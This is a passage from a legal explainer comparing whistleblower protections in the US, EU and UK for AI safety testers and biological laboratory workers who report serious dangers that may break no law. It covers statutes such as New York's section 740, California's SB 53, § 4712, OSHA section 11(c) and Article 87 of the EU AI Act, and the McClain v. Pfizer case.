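Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who discloses a practice of her employer that she reasonably believes either violates a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). The earlier wording, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required a violation of law that itself created such a danger. The governor signed the amendment in October 2021, and it took effect on 26 January 2022, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections* (2022).

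Legislators changed the wording to help people who report crimes such as tax evasion, which don't endanger anyone's health. In a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, a judge explained this history and noted that courts had routinely dismissed claims under the old wording when the violation posed no specific danger to public health. The new wording also helps people who report a real danger when nobody has broken a law. People who remember the old statute may still underestimate how much protection the present one gives.

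Illinois made a similar change. The Illinois General Assembly's current *Whistleblower Act* lets an employee report a practice that she believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". She can report it to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. Neither state sets a minimum number of deaths, limits the danger to certain kinds of AI misuse or requires the employer to have trained a large model. The explosives example, which SB 53 excludes, could qualify in both states.

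The tester would have the same difficulty showing that the danger is "specific" as under the federal contractor statutes. This would be a little easier in Illinois, which requires only a good-faith belief, than in New York, which requires a reasonable one.

Both states also protect more kinds of worker than California does. New York's definition of an employee includes an independent contractor who does work that advances the employer's business, unless the contractor is an employer herself. Illinois treats a worker as an employee unless all three of these conditions are true:

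- she is free from the employer's control, both in her contract and in practice
- her work is outside the employer's usual business, or she does it away from all the employer's premises
- she has an independently established trade or business

A freelance red-teamer who gets most of her work from one developer may well fail the last of these conditions, and Illinois law would then protect her.

California and Illinois let the tester go straight to the authorities. In New York, she must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. Of the rule's five exceptions, she could rely on the one for an imminent and serious danger or the one for a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The second looks promising because her company released the model after seeing her results. But a court would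 not rule on that until after she had lost her job, so emailing her manager before she contacts the government would be a simple precaution.

Only New York protects a worker who objects to or refuses to take part in a dangerous practice that breaks no law. If the tester declined to prepare the model for release, New York's section 740 would cover her refusal. The corresponding rules in California's section 1102.5 and in Illinois protect only workers who refuse to take part in a violation.

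The remedies differ too. In New York a worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. She can get her job back and recover lost pay, legal costs and a penalty of up to $10,000, with punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. Retaliation includes threatening to report her to the immigration authorities, which matters in an industry that employs many people on visas. But the employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, which it does not have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The court may also order the worker to pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

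An employer in Illinois has a defence only if it acted "solely" on other grounds, so mixed motives are not enough. A worker who wins can recover back pay with 9 per cent interest and up to $10,000 in additional damages, and the court must award a further $10,000 penalty. Retaliation is also a misdemeanour, and the state Attorney General can sue on the worker's behalf.

None of these statutes gives much protection to a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation who tests another company's model. New York and Illinois protect reports about the practices of the worker's own employer, but here the developer is releasing the dangerous model. SB 53 protects only the developer's employees. Section 1102.5 is slightly more useful to her because the violation need not be her employer's. It would prohibit the evaluation organisation from dismissing her for reporting the developer's breach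 of SB 53, but it would not prevent the developer from cutting off her access to its models.

The table below applies the California and New York statutes to the tester, the server engineer and a freelancer who does the same work as the tester. In each case, the company is a frontier developer, the danger meets SB 53's definition and nobody has broken a law.

| Who reports | To whom | California | New York |
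|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, an employee | Her manager | SB 53 protects her | Section 740 protects her |
| Tester, an employee | The government | SB 53 protects her if she goes to the Attorney General or a federal authority | Section 740 protects her if she told a supervisor first or an exception applies |
| Server engineer, an employee | Her manager | Neither statute protects her | Section 740 protects her |
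| Server engineer, an employee | The government | Neither statute protects her | Section 740 protects her if she told a supervisor first or an exception applies |
| Freelance tester | A supervisor at the company | Neither statute protects her unless a court treats her as an employee | Section 740 protects her |
| Freelance tester | The government | Neither statute protects her unless a court treats her as an employee | Section 740 protects her if she told a supervisor first or an exception applies |

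If the likely attack would injure 40 people instead of 60, or if the company's largest model used slightly less computing power than the threshold, SB 53 would no longer apply and nobody in the California column would have statutory protection. The New York column would stay the same. A Californian employee could still sue under the public-policy exception, but the outcome would be uncertain.

### Newer state laws on AI

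Several states have since copied parts of SB 53, though the copies are weaker than they look.

Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of SB 53's whistleblower rules, including the definition of a covered employee and the threshold of more than 50 people. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports, which avoids the omission in California's law.

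But SB 315 leaves out rules that help an employee win in court, such as those on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary orders. It also creates no right for individuals to sue over violations of the act. Its civil penalties cover missing documents, false statements, skipped audits, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework, but not retaliation. If a company punishes a covered employee for a report under section 20, the employee would therefore do better to sue under the general Whistleblower Act, which already protects reports of danger from employees in any job.

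SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act to protect anyone who discloses "in good faith any violation" of the new AI rules. The act's main existing protections specify who must receive the disclosure, but this one does not. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a journalist, which no other state statute described here does. A company would surely argue that legislators did not intend this, and no court can have considered it yet. SB 315 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but a drafting slip makes the exemption refer to reports made under section 30, which does not deal with whistleblowing. Unless another exemption applied, someone could argue that the tester's report under section 20 was open to the public.

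Connecticut's law has been in force since 1 October 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). The whistleblower section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers frontier developers that do business in the state. It uses SB 53's thresholds but drops models that evade human control from the definition of catastrophic risk. Its main prohibition forbids a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that allows a manager to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger. A company that fired the tester without having such a rule could argue that it had complied. Legislators probably meant to forbid the firing too, but they did not state this plainly.

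The Connecticut section also does not expressly let the tester sue. The state's Attorney General enforces it, and the penalty of up to $1,000 per violation goes to the state. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The 2025 proposal for New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, included whistleblower provisions, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. An amendment later removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

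Section 740 already covers AI workers in New York, so the loss is smaller than it seems. The section will also cover reports that a developer has broken the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists duties under the Act on securing unreleased model weights, responding to critical safety incidents and managing the risks of a company's internal use of its models.

Another deletion affects the tester more directly. Under the original RAISE Act, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version removed this prohibition, along with a requirement for annual independent audits. Under that prohibition, the tester could have reported the release itself as a violation of law. Now she must show a substantial and specific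 danger, or find another duty that the company has broken.

### Misled investors and federal contracts

Federal securities law can help the tester only if the company misled investors, for example by telling them that it never releases a model able to help with biological weapons. Without such a statement, releasing even a very dangerous model would not by itself be securities fraud. A false statement must also be important enough to affect an investor's decision.

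The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cover a report to her supervisor if the company were publicly traded, but several frontier developers have been privately owned. The Dodd-Frank Act can apply more broadly. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that AI employees can seek its protection when a company that is publicly traded or registered with the SEC violates securities laws in deploying or marketing its technology or in soliciting investors.

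In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, an executive at a real estate company, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations but had not told the SEC before the company dismissed him. So if the tester works for a private developer and tells only her manager that investors have been misled, she may have no protection under either statute. Telling her manager first is the cautious course under New York's section 740, but Dodd-Frank's ban doesn't protect her until she has also reported to the SEC. A lawyer might advise her to contact both on the same day.

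A federal contract could fill the gap in any state, because the federal contractor and grantee statutes protect reports of a substantial and specific danger. It is less certain that these statutes cover a tester because her company does defence work. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced an award of up to $200 million to an OpenAI subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The award was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement outside the ordinary procurement rules. A tester employed by the parent company would have to persuade a court that her own employer was a contractor and that such an agreement counts as a contract or grant. Her claim would be simpler if her employer had sold its model under an ordinary contract, or had supplied it as a subcontractor to a company that had one. Her lawyer would need to see the agreement to know what kind it was, and a safety tester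 is unlikely to have a copy.

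## Are people in biological laboratories better or worse protected?

Laboratory workers who are employed by the federal government or funded by a federal grant are usually better protected than AI workers, because they are protected when they report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Workers at privately funded laboratories and DNA companies may be no better off than the AI tester, and their main federal protection gives them only 30 days to complain.

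Gonzalez and Sutton (2012) called this area of law a "complex patchwork" in *Whistleblower and Liability Protections for Scientific Laboratory Employees*. They found that protection varied substantially with the laboratory's location and whether it was public or private. Congress has since passed § 4712, the contractor and grantee statute, which made the source of the laboratory's funding just as important. Location matters even more than it did in 2012, because New York and Illinois have begun to protect people who report dangers that don't break the law.

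### Which laboratory rules are binding

Whether the technician's failed exhaust filter breaks a law depends on which virus she works with and who funds the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that the Federal Select Agent Program is the only set of federal biosafety rules with enforceable legal penalties. Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, which had 68 entries in August 2024. A laboratory that holds one must register, put its staff through federal background checks, and have plans for safety, security and emergencies. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can fine violators. In 2022 the program had 234 registered organisations and 8,516 registered people.

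Most other rules are advice or conditions of funding. The main US biosafety manual, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH, describes four levels of containment but is only advisory. To receive NIH grants, institutions must follow its guidelines for work with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. These guidelines can apply to a whole institution, including projects that NIH does not fund. Privately funded research is generally outside federal policy. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office found no national standards for designing, building or running high-containment laboratories.

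If the technician's virus is a select agent, she can probably point to a breach of federal regulations. If it is not, but NIH funds the university, the university may have broken a condition of its grant. That is enough for a serious complaint to NIH, but a court might not treat a grant condition as a law or regulation under a statute like California's section 1102.5. If a private company funds the laboratory instead, the laboratory may have ignored only an advisory manual.

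In a state that protects only reports of violations, she could still argue that she reasonably believed the broken filter violated the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the main federal law on workplace safety. The Act's general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Her argument is stronger if the filter endangers her colleagues than if it endangers only the neighbours. A technician in California would have a stronger argument, because the state's workplace rules on airborne diseases cover laboratories.

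Staff who screen orders at DNA companies have a harder problem. The White House has issued a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, but it is only guidance. A screener who learns that her company has shipped part of a dangerous virus to a customer nobody checked may, like the AI tester, have no violation to report.

### Federal scientists

Most scientists at executive-branch agencies, such as the CDC, have the broadest protection of any laboratory workers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing* explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers five subjects, including a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety. The five closely resemble those in § 4712, but none has to be linked to a contract or grant, so a CDC technician could report the filter regardless of which virus was in the room.

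The Act also protects a federal scientist who tells a co-worker, an inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal staff. She can also tell a journalist, unless a statute or executive order forbids release of the information. That exception matters in laboratories that do classified work. Neither § 4712 nor California's SB 53 protects reports to the press.

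In 2012 Congress added protection for reports of scientific censorship, which it defined as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research, analysis or technical information. The censorship must be or cause one of the five kinds of misconduct. For example, if a manager deleted the failed filter tests from a safety report, the technician could report the deletion as well as the filter.

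The Act does not usually protect a scientist who merely disagrees with agency policy. This limit matters in the dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced abilities. A government virologist who thinks her agency should never fund experiments to make influenza spread more easily is protected only if she reasonably believes that the policy is, or would cause, one of the listed kinds of misconduct. She is much more likely to be protected if she can name an experiment, a laboratory and a fault in its containment. At least 20 agencies also have policies on scientific integrity, but reporting a breach of one does not by itself qualify for protection under the Act.

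The Act excludes some confidential and policy-making posts, so a senior scientist's protection can depend on how the government classifies her job. A covered scientist normally complains to the Office of Special Counsel first and can then take her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative tribunal that decides cases without a jury.

The Scientist's *The Plight of the Whistleblower* describes the case of David Lewis, a microbiologist at the Environmental Protection Agency who wrote in *Nature* about harm from the dust of sewage sludge used as fertiliser. He clashed with his superiors and lost his job. Lewis had expected his data to be judged on its merits, and he came to think that the law gave federal employees too little protection. This is his side of the dispute, and he was dismissed before the 2012 amendment on censorship.

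### Federal grants and state universities

§ 4712 protects academic staff on federal grants in much the same way as the Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees, and it would let the technician sue a private university. A state university may be able to block that lawsuit. States have sovereign immunity, which generally prevents individuals from suing them for damages in federal court unless the state agrees or Congress has validly removed the immunity. Courts often treat a state university as part of the state, and § 4712 does not mention sovereign immunity. The university could therefore accept that the statute binds it and still ask a judge to dismiss the technician's claim.

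Florida International University's *Notice to Employees of Whistleblower Protection* tells researchers at the state university that § 4712 applies to employees working on federal grants. Such a notice is useful evidence that the university knows its duties, but it does not settle whether a dismissed employee can sue.

The technician's best route may be through the agency that awarded the grant, which can order the university to take her back without her having to sue. If the university refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and sovereign immunity does not protect a state from a suit by the federal government. If the inspector general finds against her, she could start again in court against a private university, but at a state university the finding might end her federal claim. She should therefore prepare her complaint to the inspector general as carefully as she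 would for a trial.

State law may offer another remedy, but its terms and the state's willingness to be sued both vary. The federal workplace safety law does little to help, because it excludes state and local government employees unless their state runs a federally approved safety programme, which must offer similar protection. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, counts public employees in the remaining states, which include Florida, among the workers the law leaves unprotected.

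### Private laboratories and the 30-day deadline

Staff at a biotech company with no federal contracts or grants must rely on state law and on section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects private-sector employees who raise concerns about health and safety at work.

Section 11(c) protects many kinds of conduct. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act)*, an employee may complain to a manager, to OSHA or to a local health department, ask questions about a hazard, or request safety records. She is also covered if she speaks to the news media about unsafe conditions, if her employer wrongly suspects her of complaining, or if it punishes her because her husband complained. The protection applies even if safety is part of her job, so a company's biosafety officer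 is covered.

An employee may also refuse a dangerous task, but only if she reasonably fears death or serious injury, acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative. There must also be too little time for OSHA to deal with the danger, and she must first ask her employer to correct it if she can. A laboratory worker who refuses to enter a contaminated room may meet these conditions, but one who stays at home for months while she negotiates about safety probably will not.

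Enforcement is much weaker. The employee has 30 days from the retaliation to complain to OSHA. If OSHA finds that her complaint has merit, the Secretary of Labor may sue on her behalf, but if the government declines, she cannot sue under section 11(c) herself. She must also show that she would have kept her job if she had not reported, which is harder than showing that reporting contributed to her dismissal.

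Congress has given workers in some other industries considerably more protection. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) covers more than 20 laws, none of them written for biological laboratories. The table compares section 11(c) with the laws on nuclear power and food safety.

| | Section 11(c) | Nuclear industry | Food industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 30 days | 180 days | 180 days |
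| Can the worker go to court if the Labor Department is slow? | No | Yes, after 365 days | Yes, after 210 days |
| Required link between report and retaliation | The employer would not have acted without the report | The report was a contributing factor | The report was a contributing factor |

The food safety law covers food-testing laboratories, so someone who tests lettuce for bacteria has six times as long to complain as someone who grows a far more dangerous microbe at a private research company. The food tester can also take her case to court herself.

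Section 11(c) also covers only dangers at work. This is a problem for the technician, because an exhaust filter mainly protects people outside the laboratory. She should explain how the fault could also harm staff, such as a maintenance worker on the roof beside the exhaust. The DNA screener can't make a similar argument, because the virus fragment doesn't make her office unsafe, even though it may endanger thousands of people.

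The federal Superfund law on hazardous waste (CERCLA) might help the technician. It protects employees who report accidental releases of pollutants, and its definition of a pollutant includes disease-causing agents. It has the same 30-day deadline as section 11(c), but the employee can have a hearing before an administrative law judge and needs to show only that her report was a motivating factor in the retaliation. However, a broken filter may not count as a release until someone shows that the virus escaped. A lawyer might file under both laws in case one claim is dismissed.

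A contract laboratory or DNA company can still come under § 4712 if it takes federal work. A laboratory that runs tests for a federal contractor is probably a subcontractor. A company that sells DNA to a university with a federal grant is less certain to qualify, because its lawyers would argue that it is an ordinary supplier.

### *McClain v. Pfizer*

Becky McClain, a molecular biologist who had worked on vaccine development at Pfizer's site in Groton, lost her federal complaint against the drug company and then won about $2.3 million under Connecticut law. *McClain v. Pfizer, Inc* (2010), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, sets out both sides' accounts of what happened in Groton.

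In September 2002 McClain noticed a foul smell from a laminar hood, a cabinet that blows filtered air over cell cultures to keep them clean. She and her supervisor became ill. A repair technician and a cleaner later had the same symptoms, according to the supervisor's email to management. Pfizer replaced the filter and then the whole hood, but the smell persisted until the company replaced the hood again in August 2003.

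McClain's second complaint concerned a lentivirus, a type of virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. She said a colleague had used lentivirus material without containment on a bench where she did office work without gloves. Pfizer replied that the virus could not reproduce or infect people, and that staff in another building had washed the cells free of live virus before bringing them to her laboratory.

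She also said that her supervisor had told her not to make too much of safety and had threatened her with a poor performance review. The Day's *Pfizer ignored safety matters, former employee testifies in trial* reported her testimony that the company had removed her from a safety committee after she pressed her complaints. In January 2004 she received a performance review that rated her as only partially meeting expectations. She went on medical leave the following month.

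Her doctor cleared her to return in June 2004, but she wanted safety assurances first. Pfizer put her on unpaid leave in October and dismissed her in May 2005, saying she had abandoned her job.

McClain complained to OSHA in November 2004. OSHA dismissed the complaint a year later and rejected her appeal in March 2006. It found that Pfizer had made substantial efforts to address her concerns and that her refusal to return was a legitimate reason for firing her. In September 2006 it sent a fuller explanation and told her the decision was final.

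Her supporters instead blamed the dismissal on federal safety laws that had not kept up with the hazards in modern laboratories, according to The Day's *Ex-Pfizer scientist wins $1.37 million in federal lawsuit* (2010). The opinion does not directly support that explanation, because OSHA's stated reason concerned her absence. But federal safety rules cover chemical hazards in laboratories more thoroughly than biological ones. In 2016, staff at another Connecticut laboratory complained to OSHA of sore throats, headaches and trouble breathing. OSHA inspected and cited the company for 17 violations, with fines of about $152,000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA cites Connecticut diagnostic laboratory for inadequately protecting its employees* (2016). In that case OSHA could apply its laboratory standard for hazardous chemicals. It has a standard for pathogens carried in blood,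 but no equally general one for biological agents in laboratories.

Since section 11(c) did not let McClain sue Pfizer herself, she turned to state law. One Connecticut statute forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to a public body. Her failed OSHA complaint helped her here because it counted as such a report, and Pfizer had received notice of it four months before dismissing her. Another protects employees who speak on matters of public concern and, unusually, extends the constitutional right to free speech to private workplaces.

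She nearly lost the first of these claims over a deadline. An employee had to sue within 90 days of the final administrative decision, and Pfizer argued that OSHA's decision had become final in March 2006, seven months before she sued. The judge disagreed because nothing in the record showed that OSHA's appeals committee had decided her case. A worker who pursues a federal complaint should therefore check whether the time limit for a state claim is already running.

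Most of her other claims failed. The court dismissed five of them in 2008, including one for wrongful termination and one for failing to keep the workplace safe. In 2010 it rejected her claim that Pfizer's misconduct had made her ill. State workers' compensation law generally prevents employees from suing over injuries at work, and she had only speculation that the fumes or the virus had caused her illness.

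The jury found for her on both retaliation claims and awarded $1.37 million, half for financial loss and half for distress. In *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut added $456,667 for her lawyers and $468,844 in punitive damages. The verdict means the jury believed Pfizer had punished her for speaking. She did not have to prove that the lentivirus was dangerous, so the verdict does not establish that it was.

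Pfizer appealed and lost in December 2012, eight years after Becky McClain complained to OSHA. The following month, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Becky McClain, Pfizer and the Safety of Genetic Engineering* (2013) reported that she was still waiting to be paid.

Pfizer argued late in the appeal that the free-speech statute did not protect McClain because she had spoken as part of her job. It relied on *Schumann v. Dianon Systems* (2012), in which the Connecticut Supreme Court had ruled against a pathologist at a diagnostic laboratory on that ground. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit declined to consider the argument in *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* (2012) because Pfizer had left it out of its written arguments. Had Pfizer raised it in time, McClain might have lost her free-speech claim. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the Connecticut Supreme Court read the state constitution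 more broadly, holding that it can protect what employees say at work about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. A biosafety officer in Connecticut is therefore better protected than *Schumann* suggested.

The case is weak evidence about other states. *Court of Appeals affirms $1.37 million verdict for Connecticut whistleblower* (2013), a post on a New York law blog, called Connecticut's employment laws much more favourable to employees than New York's. New York has since rewritten its statute, so the comparison is out of date. In a state with neither kind of statute, OSHA's dismissal of her complaint might have left her with only the uncertain public-policy exception.

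### Students, visiting researchers and biosafety committees

Many people in university laboratories do not have an ordinary job there. Section 4712 and section 11(c) both protect employees, so whether they cover a student may depend on how the university pays her. A doctoral student paid wages as a research assistant has a good argument that she is an employee, while a student on an outside fellowship or an undergraduate volunteering for experience has a weaker one. The harm a student fears may also be academic, such as a supervisor withholding a recommendation or taking her name off a paper. She would have to persuade a court that this was discrimination in employment.

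A visiting researcher usually works for another institution. If her home university sends her to the laboratory under a shared federal grant, § 4712 should stop the home university from punishing her for a report. It less clearly protects her from the host laboratory, which can end her visit without dismissing her from any job. If the host also sponsors her visa, she may have to leave the country when the visit ends.

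Institutional biosafety committees review research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material under the NIH guidelines, and many universities ask them to review other hazardous work too. Some members are university staff and can use the same laws as their colleagues. But a member who raises a danger only during a committee meeting may not have told the right person. Section 4712 requires the recipient of an internal report to have a role in addressing misconduct, and a court might decide that a committee that approves experiments has no such role. It would be safer for her to write to the university's compliance office as well.

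The guidelines also require at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. These members are normally volunteers who do not work for the university, and neither statute protects them from removal. But they have less to lose than a junior scientist, so they may be better placed to take a concern to NIH.

The table shows the main protection for each group when a worker tells an inspector general or another suitable authority about a serious danger that breaks no law.

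| Who reports | Main protection | Does it cover the danger? | Can she bring her own case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist at a federal agency | Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes, before a tribunal |
| Employee of a private university with a federal grant | § 4712 | Yes | Yes, in federal court |
| Employee of a state university with a federal grant | § 4712 and state law | Yes, under § 4712 | Uncertain, because of sovereign immunity |
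| Employee of a privately funded laboratory | Section 11(c) and state law | Under section 11(c), only if it threatens workers | Not under section 11(c), but perhaps under state law |
| Screener at a DNA company without federal work | State law | Yes in New York and Illinois, but not in states that require a violation | Depends on the state |
| Student or visitor whom the laboratory does not employ | Often none | Uncertain | Uncertain |
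| Outside member of a biosafety committee | Usually none | No | No |

### Reporting channels and proposed rules

The select agent regulations require laboratories to tell their staff how to reach the inspector general hotlines at HHS and the Department of Agriculture, where staff can report safety or security problems anonymously. Laboratories must also notify the government immediately if an agent is lost or stolen, if it escapes primary containment, or if a release exposes a worker.

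The regulations do not give a worker a separate claim for retaliation, so she must rely on another law. Reports to the hotline fit well with § 4712, which lists an inspector general among its recipients. Anonymity makes a retaliation case harder to win, though, because the technician would have to show that the university knew or suspected that she had called. She should keep a private note of the date and any reference number, in case the university later works out who reported it.

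Laboratories can also retaliate by taking away a worker's access to select agents. They must keep assessing whether each worker is suitable to handle the most dangerous of these agents. A manager could misuse that assessment to take away access from someone who complains, without dismissing her or cutting her pay. Section 4712 could apply, since it forbids discrimination as well as dismissal, but the laboratory would say it was only protecting the public.

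The NIH guidelines require institutions to report significant problems, violations and accidents to NIH, usually within 30 days. A technician who writes directly to NIH's biosafety staff should send a copy to the HHS inspector general, because a court might decide that a biosafety specialist is not a permitted recipient under § 4712.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on federally funded research that could make pathogens more dangerous or produce knowledge that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing officials to revise or replace it.

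The order could help some whistleblowers indirectly. It directs agencies to add a term to life-science grants and contracts in which the recipient agrees that compliance with the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Act also protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation. A scientist who learned that her institute was hiding prohibited experiments while collecting grant money might therefore have both a fraud case and protection for her job.

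*Whistleblower Laws, Workplace Safety and Health, and Scientific Laboratory Employees* (Gonzalez, 2012) discussed payment and protection as separate ways to encourage laboratory workers to report. The executive order could make payment available to laboratory whistleblowers, who have rarely had a financial claim, but it would not cover most safety problems. The technician's broken filter is not fraud unless the university knowingly misled the government about something that mattered to the government's decision to pay, and private individuals cannot bring such fraud suits against states. The order itself gives nobody a right to sue, and her lawyer would also need to check whether her grant contains the new term.

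Proposals in Congress have focused on the research rather than on people who report concerns about it. The Risky Research Review Act, the subject of a Senate hearing in July 2024, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senator Rand Paul reintroduced the bill in 2025. The Service also describes two broader options, extending federal oversight to some privately funded research and combining the scattered rules in one biosafety law.

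Either option would also give workers in states such as California more violations to report. If Congress made DNA screening compulsory, for example, a screener in California could report a skipped check under section 1102.5. She would still have no claim under section 11(c), because the danger would be to people outside her workplace.

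## Does European and British law leave the same gap?

European and British law leave different gaps. EU law protects only people who report breaches of certain EU rules, much as California's section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations. But the EU's AI Act gives developers such broad duties that many dangers are also breaches. British law protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, but it does not clearly make any regulator responsible for receiving reports about dangerous AI models.

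### Who and what the EU directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum standards that each EU member state must write into its own law. An employee of a private company normally sues under that national law, because a directive does not by itself bind private employers.

The directive protects more kinds of people than the American statutes do. Besides employees, it covers freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, people who work for contractors or suppliers, former workers, and job applicants who discover a breach during recruitment. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives, and "facilitators", meaning people who help someone report at work. In a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch point out that a facilitator must be an individual.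 An organisation that supports whistleblowers therefore does not qualify.

The directive could also help the researcher at an independent evaluation organisation, whom American law mostly leaves out. She may report a breach at any organisation she deals with through her work. Retaliation includes blacklisting and ending a contract for services early, so the developer could not lawfully respond to her report by ending a paid testing contract. If the partnership was unpaid, she would have to rely on the directive's wider ban on any work-related act that causes her unjustified harm.

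The main limit is on what people can report. The directive covers breaches in ten fields of EU law, including product safety, the environment, public health, privacy and network security. It also covers breaches that affect the EU's finances or internal market. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, and people can report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope, and the scope may be hard to judge without a lawyer.

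The directive allows member states to protect more than it requires, and some do. French law covers reports of a threat to the public interest, and Irish law covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety. Neither requires a breach, so a worker in France or Ireland may have protection that the directive alone would not give her.

### Reporting channels, proof and contracts

The directive encourages people to report inside their organisation first but lets them go straight to a national authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel.

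Unlike SB 53 and New York's section 740, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. She may do so immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if she reasonably believes that the authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

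In court, the worker only has to prove that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had properly justified grounds. This is easier than meeting the American contributing-factor test.

A worker who reports properly is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She is still liable if she committed a separate crime to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. The directive does not override laws on classified information or legal privilege. An employer cannot make her give up these rights through a contract, a company policy or a private arbitration agreement.

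How well the directive works depends on national law. Koivula and Koch report that every EU member state had adopted a law to carry it out by July 2025, but that a 2024 European Commission review had found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including in the breaches they covered and their protections against retaliation.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, provides that the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. An employee can therefore report a breach of the AI Act without showing that it also broke an older law on product safety or privacy.

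This protection began on 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act before then. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the directive already covered them, because the AI Act is a product safety law. That argument now matters mainly to people who reported before that date.

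The EU amended the AI Act just before the protection began. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and their most important change was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. They do not appear to have changed Article 87. The first 32 recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which give the reasons for its changes, do not mention whistleblowers. The Act still became generally applicable on 2 August, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

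The postponement reduces what some people can report, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. For example, a fault in high-risk hiring software may not count as a breach of the postponed rules until December 2027. Someone who finds one before then might still have a claim under privacy law.

The tester with the biological weapons result does not have to wait, because the duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep their models secure. If her company releases the model without adequate safeguards, she can report a failure to reduce the risk. Unlike under SB 53, she doesn't need to estimate whether an attack would hurt more than 50 people. Even if the company replied that its safeguards were adequate, she would keep her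 protection if she had reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

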